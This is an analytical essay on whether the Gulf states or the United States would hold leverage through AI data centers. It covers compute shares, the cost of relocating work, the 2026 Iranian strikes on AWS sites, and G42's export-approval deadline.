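Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Gulf shares the remaining 18% with Europe, Japan, Malaysia and the rest of the world. The Middle East Institute says the Gulf has the largest buildup of computing outside the United States and China, which may be true of announced projects but is very doubtful for working chips.

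Comparing a future campus with today's total is also misleading, because the campus will take years to build and the American total will keep growing in the meantime. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 had 15.7 GW of computing hardware. In September, when it tracked 86 sites, they held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Those figures suggest a world total of about 36 GW, of which American companies would control 29 GW. Adding a 5 GW campus to today's 29 GW makes the Gulf's share look like 15%, with no allowance for that growth.

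### What could move and what could not

Inference is usually easy to move. A developer can run identical copies of a finished model in many data centers, and if one closes, software sends its users' requests to another. Suppose a user in Dubai had to rely on a data center 5,000 km away, which is roughly the distance to Western Europe. The signal's round trip would take about 50 milliseconds:

(2 × 5,000 km) ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.05 s

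Cables take detours, so the real delay would be longer than a straight-line estimate, but few chatbot users would notice it. Emirati ministries and banks might be unable to switch to data centers abroad because their data has to stay in the country. In that case, the UAE would cut off its own institutions and do little harm to the United States.

A large training run is harder to move because it needs many chips on one fast network. Developers save copies of the unfinished model during training, so a developer that keeps copies outside the Gulf would lose only the work done since the last one. But it would still have to find an equally large block of free chips, and 10,000 at each of ten sites are much less useful for this than 100,000 in one place.

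Developers are getting better at spreading training over several sites. Ostrovsky notes that the largest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than any American power plant produces, and expects companies to connect data centers by fiber if necessary. Most research computing doesn't need so much capacity at one site. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research computing. The rest went to experiments and discarded models, and much of that work is easier to divide among sites.

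Training can also wait, at least for a while. The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) argues that developers can afford to delay the next generation of models while they sell the current one. Users of a chatbot or a payment system cannot wait that long. So although a training run is harder to relocate than inference, it is easier to postpone. A delay of several months would matter mainly if competitors kept training.

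Either kind of work is harder to move when chips are scarce everywhere. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A provider that lost its Gulf site in those conditions would have to take chips away from other customers.

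For now, the largest AI developers could probably replace lost Gulf computing by outbidding other users. Josh You finds that these developers do not use most of the world's AI computing, but he expects their share to grow considerably within a few years. By 2028 or 2030, OpenAI might have to outbid Anthropic or Google for replacement chips, and those companies would be much less willing than other users to give theirs up.

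Withholding Gulf computing would mostly raise prices. For illustration, if a 10% price increase cut demand by 5%, losing 2% of supply would raise prices by about 4%. The same loss would raise prices more if customers had fewer alternatives.

### How much spare capacity would providers need?

AI data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the average is 70% everywhere. A 1 GW site in the Gulf would then be doing 0.7 GW worth of work. If American companies had to move all of it to the 28 GW or so that they control elsewhere today, average use at those sites would have to rise from 70% to 72.5%:

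0.7 ÷ 28 = 0.025

For a 5 GW campus in 2030, with 100 GW elsewhere, it would have to rise to 73.5%:

(5 × 0.7) ÷ 100 = 0.035

In the first case, providers would therefore need free capacity equal to 2% or 3% of what they run, and in the second, 3% or 4%. The Gulf sites might run at full power at busy times, so providers would need the full 1 GW or 5 GW in reserve to guarantee uninterrupted service.

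These figures make the move look easier than it would be. A chip waiting for data draws less power, but a customer may still have rented it. The free chips may have too little memory for the model, or the provider may have promised them to someone else.

If no free capacity existed, a replacement would have to be built. In a model cited by Just Security, building a 100 MW data center takes around two years in the United States and took about 22 months in the UAE before the war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, a year without 1 GW would cost over $5 billion, and a year without 5 GW over $25 billion. Those sums are large for the companies involved but small compared with the AI industry's annual capital spending, which Josh You says is approaching $1 trillion.

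Epoch AI puts the cost of the full 1 GW at Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, but America would not bear most of the hardware loss, because G42 probably owns the chips. American companies would mainly lose the use of them.

### A small loss for the country could be a large one for OpenAI

OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025, by its own account. Losing 1 GW then would have removed about half of it. By early 2028 the same loss would matter less, because OpenAI is growing. If its capacity doubles each year, it will have 7.6 GW by then, and Stargate UAE's 1 GW will be 13% of the total. If its capacity triples each year, the share will be 6%.

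OpenAI has several American alternatives to Gulf sites. Its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW in November 2026, and another in New Mexico should reach 1,750 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Local opposition could limit OpenAI's expansion at home. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has another site, has banned future data centers.

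OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus in September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Until it signs one, Abu Dhabi has little computing to withhold from OpenAI.

### What happened when Iran hit Amazon's data centers

The 2026 Iran war is the nearest thing to a test of suddenly losing Gulf computing. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, and early on March 1, Iranian drones struck data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. This was apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscaler's data center, according to The Stack.

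AWS groups its data centers into regions, such as the UAE or Bahrain, and divides each region into separate availability zones. A customer that keeps copies in two zones should be able to keep operating if one fails. The UAE region has three zones. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones directly hit two facilities in the UAE and that another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage.

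Two of AWS's three zones in the UAE were badly impaired. AWS listed 25 services as interrupted and 34 more as affected, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. Companies rent these services, such as storage and databases, to run their apps, so a single failure can stop many companies' apps. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports disruptions to banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

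| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1–3 | Drones damage three AWS facilities in the UAE and Bahrain |
| Later in March | A second disruption hits the Bahrain region |
| April | Another Bahrain zone fails, which takes the whole region offline |
| April 30 | AWS expects recovery in the UAE to take several months; 37 services there are still disrupted |
| July | After a ceasefire collapses, Iranian missiles hit AWS in Bahrain again |
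| September 15 | AWS announces that it cannot restore some of the data |

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. A customer with copies in the two damaged Emirati zones had followed the standard advice but lost access to both.

AWS told customers to move everything they could still reach to other regions and to restore the rest from backups stored elsewhere. It also stopped billing in the UAE region, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By September most customers were running in other regions.

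AWS said on September 15 that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones or only in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). More than six months after the first strikes, it was still working on the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had been running normally in early March. It gave no completion date for the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

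The July strikes probably interrupted little, since AWS's Bahrain region was already offline. Iranian state media claimed that missiles had "destroyed" the data center. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the US military, according to EnterpriseAM. The military uses AWS, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it.

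### What the strikes show about a sudden loss

The strikes did most of their known damage to people and businesses in the region. Christian also mentions disruptions elsewhere, but nobody has reported a serious shortage of computing in the United States. A company with a global network could replace the lost capacity, but a customer who kept the only copy of its data in Bahrain lost it for good. Backing up data elsewhere costs much less than keeping a spare data center, so an operator that feared a cutoff would make backups first.

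AI work would be harder to move than most of what AWS was running. The data centers Iran hit were not AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Ordinary cloud software runs on common processors that Amazon has all over the world, whereas large blocks of the newest AI chips are scarce. The war has shown how quickly customers can leave a damaged region, but not whether anyone could move a gigawatt of AI work elsewhere.

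A cutoff by the host government would also differ from an attack by Iran, which destroyed equipment without offering to restore it. Abu Dhabi would want a concession, so it would have to keep the machines ready to turn back on. Customers who expected service to return within days might wait instead of moving, which would make a short cutoff less damaging than a missile strike.

In other ways, the host could do more harm than Iran did. Iran had to hit each building, and its first strikes left one of the three Emirati zones working. The Emirati government could close all three by order, so keeping copies in different parts of the country would offer no protection. It could also block an operator's data cables before customers had copied their files.

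A host that threatens a cutoff has to give the customer time to comply, and the customer can use that time to prepare. If Abu Dhabi warned OpenAI that it would cut the power in two weeks, OpenAI could copy its data and rent chips elsewhere before then. A cutoff without warning would do more damage, but it would also use up much of the host's leverage.

### Is the Gulf another Taiwan?

CSIS, the Washington think tank, argues that computing could bind the United States to the Gulf as oil once did, but it notes that no single region controls computing as a major oil producer can control oil. AI depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, and different countries supply them.

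Taiwan comes much closer to that kind of control, because TSMC's factories there make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Like Taiwan, the Gulf is far from the United States and within range of a hostile power's missiles, so people may reasonably worry that a large Gulf campus would create a similar dependence.

The two losses would work very differently, though. If the Gulf closed its data centers, the chips there would stop, but data centers elsewhere would keep running and Taiwan would keep making new chips. If Taiwan's factories stopped, existing data centers would keep running everywhere, but almost no new chips would arrive. Computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so after one year without new chips the world would have 62% less of it than expected:

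1 − (1 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 0.62

That figure assumes no stockpiles and no production elsewhere, so the real one would be somewhat lower. But it is still about 30 times Stargate UAE's 1.9% share at 1 GW, and roughly ten times the whole 5 GW campus's share.

Taiwan could also help replace what the Gulf withheld. If world capacity grows from 52 million to 135 million H100e during 2027, chipmakers will supply the equivalent of a full Stargate UAE about every nine days:

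2.02 ÷ (135 − 52) × 365 ≈ 9

Buyers will already have claimed most of those chips, and all of them need buildings and electricity. But Gulf data centers, however many there are, could not replace Taiwan's factories.

In the same article on the Iran war, Epoch AI rates the importance of Asian chip factories to AI as "critically high" and that of Gulf data centers as "medium". It doubts that the Gulf would have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, even without the war. The Gulf states produce only about 2% of the world's GDP, and their workforce and electricity supply are small compared with those of the United States or Europe. Epoch AI considers Gulf investment in AI more important than Gulf data centers, but that investment amounts to only tens of billions of dollars a year in an industry that may soon spend a trillion.

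### When would the loss become a national problem?

A reasonable threshold is about 10% of American-controlled AI computing. If American data centers run at 70% of capacity on average and can sustain 80%, the top of the range that Epoch AI gives, they can absorb the loss of one-eighth of the total:

1 − (0.70 ÷ 0.80) = 0.125

If they already run at 75%, the limit is about 6%. Beyond that, providers would have to turn customers away until new data centers opened, which could take two years. Since power use is only a rough guide to spare computing, the limit could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower.

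The Abu Dhabi campus would stay below 10% if the United States gets anywhere near 100 GW. The Gulf could pass the threshold if American construction stalled. Suppose the UAE completed its 5 GW and Humain met its target of 3 GW by 2030, while American companies had only 50 GW everywhere else. The Gulf would then have 14% of the total:

8 ÷ (50 + 8) ≈ 0.14

For that to happen, Gulf countries would have to meet targets they are far from meeting today, and American companies would have to use nearly all of the new capacity.

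Losing even a 2% share could be dangerous, depending on what the computing is used for. If OpenAI trained its next major model in Abu Dhabi and had no other block of chips large enough, a cutoff could delay the model by months. The best openly available model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI. A six-month delay could therefore erase most of OpenAI's lead over open models in that area. The United States would lose less than OpenAI, because Anthropic and Google could continue training models elsewhere.

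A much smaller loss could be a national problem if it disabled a military or emergency system. If the US armed forces depended on a model that ran only in the Gulf, losing a few racks during a war could matter more than losing a gigawatt of ordinary chatbot service. The military could remove most of that danger at little cost by setting up a second copy in another country before a crisis.

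## Would either side carry out its threat?

Neither side is likely to cut the other off completely, because each would usually lose more by doing so than by backing down. Smaller threats are easier to believe. For example, Washington could let G42's chip approval lapse, or Abu Dhabi could delay handing over a data hall. When Gulf states have put real pressure on Washington, they have used oil and military bases, not computing.

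### When a threat works

The target of a threat can give in and pay the cost of the concession, or refuse and risk the punishment. It should give in if:

probability of punishment × loss from punishment > cost of yielding

Suppose, for illustration, that the target would lose 10 if punished and 4 if it yielded. It should yield only if it thinks the probability of punishment is above 0.4. If the demand were smaller and the target would lose only 1 by yielding, a probability above 0.1 would be enough. A doubtful threat can therefore win a small concession. But if the target would lose less from the punishment than from yielding, it should refuse even if punishment is certain.

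A chip cutoff would leave G42 with empty buildings, so even a modest risk of a cutoff might persuade it to check its customers more carefully. Turning G42 into an American company would be a much bigger concession, so Washington would need a much more believable threat to get it. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status without restructuring G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). She thinks the rule will stay vague as long as Washington sees commercial benefits and no evidence of risk.

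A shutdown of Gulf data centers would do the United States almost no harm in late 2026, so even a believable threat of one could win almost no concessions. Once Stargate UAE has a gigawatt running, a shutdown could hurt OpenAI badly, and Abu Dhabi might use the threat to get a better price or priority for local customers. It would still struggle to change American foreign policy, because the loss to the United States as a whole would be small.

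### How much the threatener would lose

A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Slantchev (2014) shows this in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on credible threats, with a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis. In a war, the United States loses 10 and the Soviet Union loses 5. If Soviet ships run the American blockade, the United States loses 15 by backing down but only 10 by fighting, so it fights. The Soviets can predict this, so they turn back and lose 2 instead of 5.

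Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* also argues that the harm a threat would do to the threatener need not matter much if the target believes the threat. But that harm can make the target doubt it. To judge whether a threat is believable, the target has to consider whether the threatener would lose more by acting or by backing down.

If Washington cut off the UAE, Nvidia would lose sales, OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft would have to abandon or shrink their Emirati plans, and the Emirati investment pledge would be at risk. Backing down would do the United States less harm than carrying out the threat over a late report or a badly screened customer. But if investigators caught G42 supplying the Chinese military, Congress would make it politically very hard to back down, and the threat would become believable.

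A Gulf government that shut down an American data center would lose income and damage its reputation with every other customer. It would also risk losing new chips, American weapons and its assets in the United States. It would accept those losses only in an extreme situation, most plausibly a war in which Iran attacks data centers for helping the US military, the reason Iran gave for striking Amazon in Bahrain. A host that feared for its own cities might then threaten to cut off an operator's electricity unless the operator stopped its military work, and the operator would have good reason to believe the threat.

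### Making a threat more believable

Slantchev distinguishes between threats meant to stop someone from acting and threats meant to make someone act. The first kind can stand indefinitely, but the second needs a deadline because otherwise the target can stall. Washington's rules against passing chips to China are the first kind, while its demand that G42 become American is the second, with a deadline of April 6, 2027.

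Threats are also more believable if they take effect automatically. G42's approval expires on that date unless the Commerce Department acts, so officials could cut off license-free chips by doing nothing. But they can also renew the approval whenever they like, so the punishment is not fully automatic and G42 can reasonably hope for an extension. Kody McKinley, a former US special operations soldier, proposed a stricter version in War on the Rocks. Contracts would automatically reduce a Gulf customer's computing quota if a restricted supplier gained access to its systems, and restore the quota after the customer fixed the problem.

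A leader can also make a threat more credible by handing the decision to someone tougher. The Trump administration could tell Abu Dhabi that it wants to renew the approval but Democrats in Congress will not accept renewal without new safeguards. This would work only if Emirati leaders believed that Congress could constrain the president.

A threat to punish in small steps is often more credible than a threat of one enormous punishment, and it leaves the target something to protect. Washington could delay one shipment and say that the next depends on cooperation. Abu Dhabi could do the same with data halls. The target can also undermine a threat by acting in small steps, which Slantchev calls "salami tactics". If the Emirati authorities gave local customers slightly more of a data center each month, no single change would justify a chip cutoff, yet after two years they might control most of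 it.

President Trump's threat in November 2026 to tax companies that build data centers abroad could make a later chip cutoff more believable. The tax would fall on American companies, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). If they responded by building less in the Gulf, they would have less to lose from a cutoff.

### Who depends more on whom?

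Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the standard account of this kind of power in their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*. When two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one can use this as leverage. Keohane applies the idea to American trade in *Joseph S. Nye Jr* (2025), his obituary of Nye. A country that imports more than it exports can easily hurt its partners by blocking their goods, so the United States gains power from its trade deficits.

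The United States has a goods trade surplus with the UAE. It exported $31.4 billion of goods there in 2025 and imported $7.6 billion, according to The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026). Tariffs would therefore do the UAE limited harm. Washington can do more harm by refusing to sell products the UAE cannot buy elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) argues that many global networks have a few central points that everyone else needs. A government with legal authority over such a point, and with suitable institutions at home, can gather information about everyone who passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has both powers over AI chips. Export officials can stop deliveries, and Nvidia's monitoring software can report where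 many of the chips are. The UAE and Saudi Arabia control only a few of the world's data centers, and customers can bypass them.

Dependence can also support cooperation. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes how trading partners can use "hostages", valuable things that each stands to lose if it breaks the deal. The Emiratis finance data centers in the United States, where Washington could freeze them, while American companies are putting servers and staff within Abu Dhabi's reach. Each side then has less to gain from cheating, and the side that was cheated could recover some of its losses. Offering a hostage also signals that a partner means to keep its word.

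Chips in a Gulf data center are less secure because the host country could use them itself, which makes seizing them more tempting. The threat to seize or damage them restrains their owner only if the owner believes the host would carry it out.

### Ties outside the data centers

The two sides could use several other ties against each other.

| Tie | What the Gulf could withhold | What the Gulf has at risk |
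|---|---|---|
| Investment in the United States | Money it has not yet spent | Assets that Washington could freeze |
| Stakes in AI companies | Money for future funding rounds | Shares that Washington could freeze |
| Bases and airspace | Permission for American operations | American protection, and its own territory if Iran retaliates |
| Air defense and arms | Future orders | Interceptors, spare parts and maintenance |
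| Oil | Production | Its main source of income |
| Trump family businesses | Future deals | Money already invested, and goodwill among Democrats |

Bases, airspace and Saudi oil each give the Gulf more leverage than the data centers do today. Future investment probably does too, at least with President Trump, who has made foreign investment pledges central to his trade policy.

### The investment pledge and the stakes in AI companies

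The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, about two and a half times its annual economic output, which Soliman puts at $569 billion. The pledge covers purchases as well as investments, according to Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026). The US-UAE Business Council counted more than $100 billion in deals announced in the first year.

Khaleej Times' *UAE 'ahead of schedule' to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026) reports the council's claim that the UAE is investing faster than planned. That is hard to accept, because an even pace would require $140 billion a year and the money in announced deals has not yet been spent. If spending has started slowly, though, the UAE has more left to withhold. According to the same article, the UAE and its partners have committed to building 5.7 GW of computing capacity in the United States, more than the 5 GW planned for Abu Dhabi.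 American communities and companies would notice if the money stopped.

Once the UAE has invested its money in the United States, the leverage shifts to Washington, which can freeze those investments. *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the UAE highlighted $1 trillion in US investments at a forum in New York in November 2026. Those assets are worth far more than the data centers the UAE could seize.

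A freeze on that scale would also alarm other foreign investors, so Abu Dhabi could safely ignore the threat in an ordinary dispute over a data center. It would have to take the threat seriously if it had seized American property or detained American staff.

Gulf investors have less influence over OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI than their stakes in all three suggest. MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. But Anthropic's October securities filing names no Gulf investor with the 5% stake that would require disclosure, EnterpriseAM reports. Existing investors expect the company to be worth $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, so a stake below 5% could still be worth tens of billions of dollars.

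A small shareholder cannot withdraw its money from the company or tell it where to build. It can sell its shares, but that mostly transfers them to someone else, and the shares are easy to freeze. The Gulf funds have more influence before a funding round, when a developer needs cash quickly and might agree to use a Gulf data center in return.

### Air defense, arms and the Trump family

Both Gulf states rely on American Patriot and THAAD systems to shoot down missiles, and the launchers are useless without interceptors. During a war with Iran, this dependence is far more urgent than their dependence on chips, because a government can wait several months for a new data center but not for air defense.

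Arms buyers sometimes refuse American terms. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying F-35 fighters, citing cost, technical requirements and limits on how it could use the jets. Washington had also been worried about Huawei equipment in the Emirati phone network. The UAE gave up an advanced American product that it had wanted for years, so it might also refuse chips if the conditions were harsh enough. But it already had other fighters and could buy more from France, while it has no such alternative for AI chips.

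The Trump family's business links affect what the president stands to lose personally more than what the country stands to lose. The best-known link is the 49% stake that investors including Sheikh Tahnoon bought in World Liberty Financial. Just Security notes that the company's founders also include a son of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Saudi Arabia has similar links. In 2021 its sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

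The Trump family's business deals in the Gulf could make Trump less willing to punish the host countries, since a break would endanger his family's partners and future business. This leverage is short-lived because his term ends in January 2029. Democrats already treat the payments as a scandal, so a later administration might restrict chip exports to the UAE partly to show that the payments had not influenced it.

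### When Gulf states used oil

The 1973 oil embargo is the classic case of Gulf pressure on the United States. Arab producers stopped oil exports there to punish it for supporting Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and also cut production. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. The United States stepped up its efforts to negotiate Israeli withdrawals, but it did not abandon Israel. The producers ended the embargo in March 1974, long before Israel had left most of the land it had occupied in 1967.

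The embargo showed that Gulf states would accept serious risks over an issue they cared about. It also led importing countries to build emergency oil stocks and coordinate through the new International Energy Agency, which would make a repeat less effective.

In *Power and interdependence in the Trump era* (The Strategist, 2019), Nye warned that such short-term gains can turn into long-term losses. In one of his examples, China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Japan financed an Australian producer, and China's share of world production fell from over 95% to 70% by 2018. A host government that closed a data center would give its customers a similar reason to build elsewhere. But China still produced most of the world's rare earths after eight years, so a strong supplier may be able to use its power more than once.

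In October 2022, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and their partners in the OPEC+ oil group agreed to cut their production targets by 2 million barrels a day, about 2% of world supply. The Biden administration had asked for a delay of about a month, until around the midterm elections. Saudi Arabia refused and called the cut an economic decision. President Biden promised consequences, but no major penalty followed, and in 2024 his administration resumed sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia.

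The oil production cut was believable because the producers expected to gain from higher prices. Biden's threat against Saudi Arabia was not believable, because he still wanted its help with oil, Iran and Israel. A Gulf government would find closing a data center much less attractive than cutting oil production, because it would lose income without getting a higher price.

The UAE's 2026 decision to leave OPEC weakens Abu Dhabi's ability to use oil as leverage. The UAE plans to produce more oil and invest some of the proceeds in the United States, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment*. Saudi Arabia remains the more important oil power.

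### When Saudi Arabia closed its airspace

In May 2026 Saudi Arabia barred American aircraft from taking off from Prince Sultan Air Base or crossing Saudi airspace for Project Freedom, a US mission to help stranded ships leave the Strait of Hormuz. Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom* (2026) reports the ban, citing NBC. A call from Trump to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman reportedly did not change the decision. Trump paused the mission one day after it began.

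Trump said publicly that Pakistan and other countries had asked for the pause so that talks with Iran could continue, and that may have been part of the reason. But the New York Times reported that the Saudi refusal forced Washington to stop, according to Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026). This account is plausible because American aircraft sometimes have no other route, according to a US official who spoke to NBC and is quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases*.

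The refusal was narrow. Saudi Arabia had let American aircraft use the base earlier in the war, and Saudi sources said US forces still had access for other purposes, according to This Is Beirut's *Saudi Bases Open to U.S. Despite Hormuz Operation Disagreement* (2026). Riyadh also had its own reason to refuse, since it feared the mission would restart the war. An Iranian attack on the same base had wounded several American service members in March, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base* (2026).

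The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House responded by threatening to withhold missile interceptors. Withholding them could have been devastating for Saudi Arabia. It would probably also have made the American troops and aircraft there harder to protect, giving the White House a reason not to carry out the threat.

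This dispute is better evidence of Gulf leverage than anything that has happened over data centers. Saudi Arabia withheld something that the United States needed that day and could not quickly replace. Few AI data centers will ever be both so urgently needed and so hard to replace.

### Whose leverage got the UAE its chips?

The UAE received its better export status in July 2026, after fighting alongside the United States. Both sides had some bargaining power, but the UAE's came from its military help, not its data centers.

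There is good evidence that controlling chips gave Washington leverage over the UAE, which badly wanted them. To get them, Emirati officials offered to invest, distance themselves from Huawei and cooperate more closely on security. They also indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

It is less clear that the UAE fought because of the chips. It entered the war after suffering the worst of Iran's retaliation, so it had a strong reason to strike back and might have done so without any prospect of chips.

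The war gave Emirati officials something to bargain with when they asked again for better status. Just Security argues that the administration asked for remarkably little in return, with no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. That suggests the Emiratis had leverage, but Trump officials may have considered the airstrikes enough in return.

The Journal does not report that the UAE threatened to withdraw its military help. If the UAE made no such threat, the change was more a reward for an ally than a concession under pressure. Washington also kept some leverage through the April deadline, which EnterpriseAM describes as a looming threat. EnterpriseAM also notes that the wider relationship includes security commitments and the future of US bases. Abu Dhabi could raise either when it asks for a renewal.

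### Does dependence bind the Gulf to America?

McKinley makes a strong case that American data centers and cloud services can serve some of the purposes that military bases used to serve. Once a Gulf government runs its ministries on American systems, its engineers learn American tools and it adapts its rules to American standards. Washington can influence who gets administrator access and where data goes. In his view, this gives the United States "real veto power when security lines are crossed".

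David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made a commercial version of the argument when he said that selling chips to the UAE helped make American technology the dominant standard, as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*. David Scott of MGX has similarly argued that technology becomes hard to displace once many people use it and build on it.

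McKinley's position is convincing while the Gulf is expanding and has no other large supplier. But McKinley wrote in October 2025, before the July rule freed G42 and the other approved companies from license conditions. Although switching away from American technology would still be expensive for them, Washington now has fewer ways to use that expense to win specific concessions. A customer can depend on American chips and still refuse an American request about oil or airspace, as Saudi Arabia did.

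### Does offshore computing give autocracies a hold over America?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think fierce competition among American AI developers could leave the United States dependent on Gulf rulers with close ties to China. If one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, the others will feel pressure to follow, and choices that may be sensible for each company could together create that dependence. Chips sent to the Gulf would also be unavailable to American companies, which already want more than they can get.

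The strongest version of this argument does not require a threat. If American companies had their most important systems in Abu Dhabi, officials in Washington might avoid criticizing its government or restricting its trade with China. The host would gain influence without interfering with the power supply. Oil gave Gulf governments influence partly in this way for decades.

CSIS also expects computing to bind Washington more tightly to the region. Soliman disagrees, because operators can copy systems and move work to other countries. He believes the partnership creates shared interests without obliging the United States to defend every site. The war partly supports his view, since most of Amazon's customers did move. CSIS could still be right about large AI projects if chips remain scarce and developers make no arrangements to leave.

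Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted in 2025 that Washington had the stronger position at the time. They warned against approving too much construction before securing good terms. They would let American companies build some data centers in the Gulf but keep the largest and most advanced ones elsewhere.

### Is the Gulf buying autonomy?

Soliman argues that Gulf states can become more independent by first becoming more useful to the United States. They are offering to run American technology for customers in Asia and Africa whom they can serve better than data centers in the United States can. The work brings them income, trained engineers and experience in running large sites. He expects open models, abundant energy and careful investment to give them "a spectrum of growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep".

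Eric Leandri, the chief executive of the Emirati AI company Aleria, told The National that the Gulf could be a valued partner without rebuilding the whole technology industry. Gulf investors are also keeping some options open in Europe. MGX has backed a data center near Paris for the French AI developer Mistral, and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company, according to Just Security.

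The Gulf states are still vulnerable because they will have to keep buying American replacements for their chips until other suppliers catch up. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer calls his country's plan to rent out computing power its most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail.

American threats could speed up the Gulf states' search for autonomy. Keohane observes that countries spend more to protect themselves when a trading partner is less reliable. If Washington let G42's approval lapse over a minor disagreement, it might win that dispute but also persuade every Gulf government to fund alternatives. China responded to American pressure this way, but the UAE has a much smaller economy and no chip industry to build on.

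### Has any Gulf official made the threat?

No Gulf official is known to have publicly threatened to withhold computing from the United States. Emirati officials have said the opposite. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said of American technology, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying", according to The National.

The explicit threats against Gulf data centers have come from Iran. In October 2026 the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and companies in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had put G42 on a list of 18 possible targets.

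Gulf governments have not threatened Washington publicly, but they may have done so privately. Just Security reports that Emirati leaders were growing frustrated with Washington before the July rule, but does not report what they told American officials. Emirati leaders would have had good reason to keep any threat private, because the UAE is trying to convince foreign companies that their computing will be safe there. A public threat could drive customers away even if Washington gave in.

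## Would different ownership or siting change who holds the leverage?

Selling a Gulf data center to American owners would change who loses money in a dispute. But the host government would still control the site, and Washington would still control the next shipment of chips. Location matters more than ownership, because a company with spare computing capacity in another country has much less to fear from Abu Dhabi.

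### What G42 has to do by April 2027

The July 2026 rule on chip exports to the UAE requires G42 and Core42 to apply to BIS to stay on the approved list if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", according to the Federal Register. BIS did not define "U.S. companies".

The condition of becoming American appears only in the rule's introduction. Under the binding text, the two approvals expire on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The text makes no exception for a company that becomes American, although Squire Patton Boggs and Latham & Watkins both write as if that would be enough to keep the approval. Even if G42 became a Delaware corporation in March, it would still need BIS to act before the deadline.

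Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they did not know how G42 could meet the condition, or whether to take it seriously. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) interprets the condition as a requirement to become "U.S.-headquartered". Another law firm, Akin Gump, puts "U.S. companies" in quotation marks without explaining the phrase.

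The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written a clearer test for other countries. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempts certain chip shipments to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. If BIS applied that test to G42, the company might pass by moving its head office to the United States while keeping the same Emirati shareholders. BIS has not said it will apply the test. The vagueness about G42 may be deliberate, since it lets officials decide later how much to demand.

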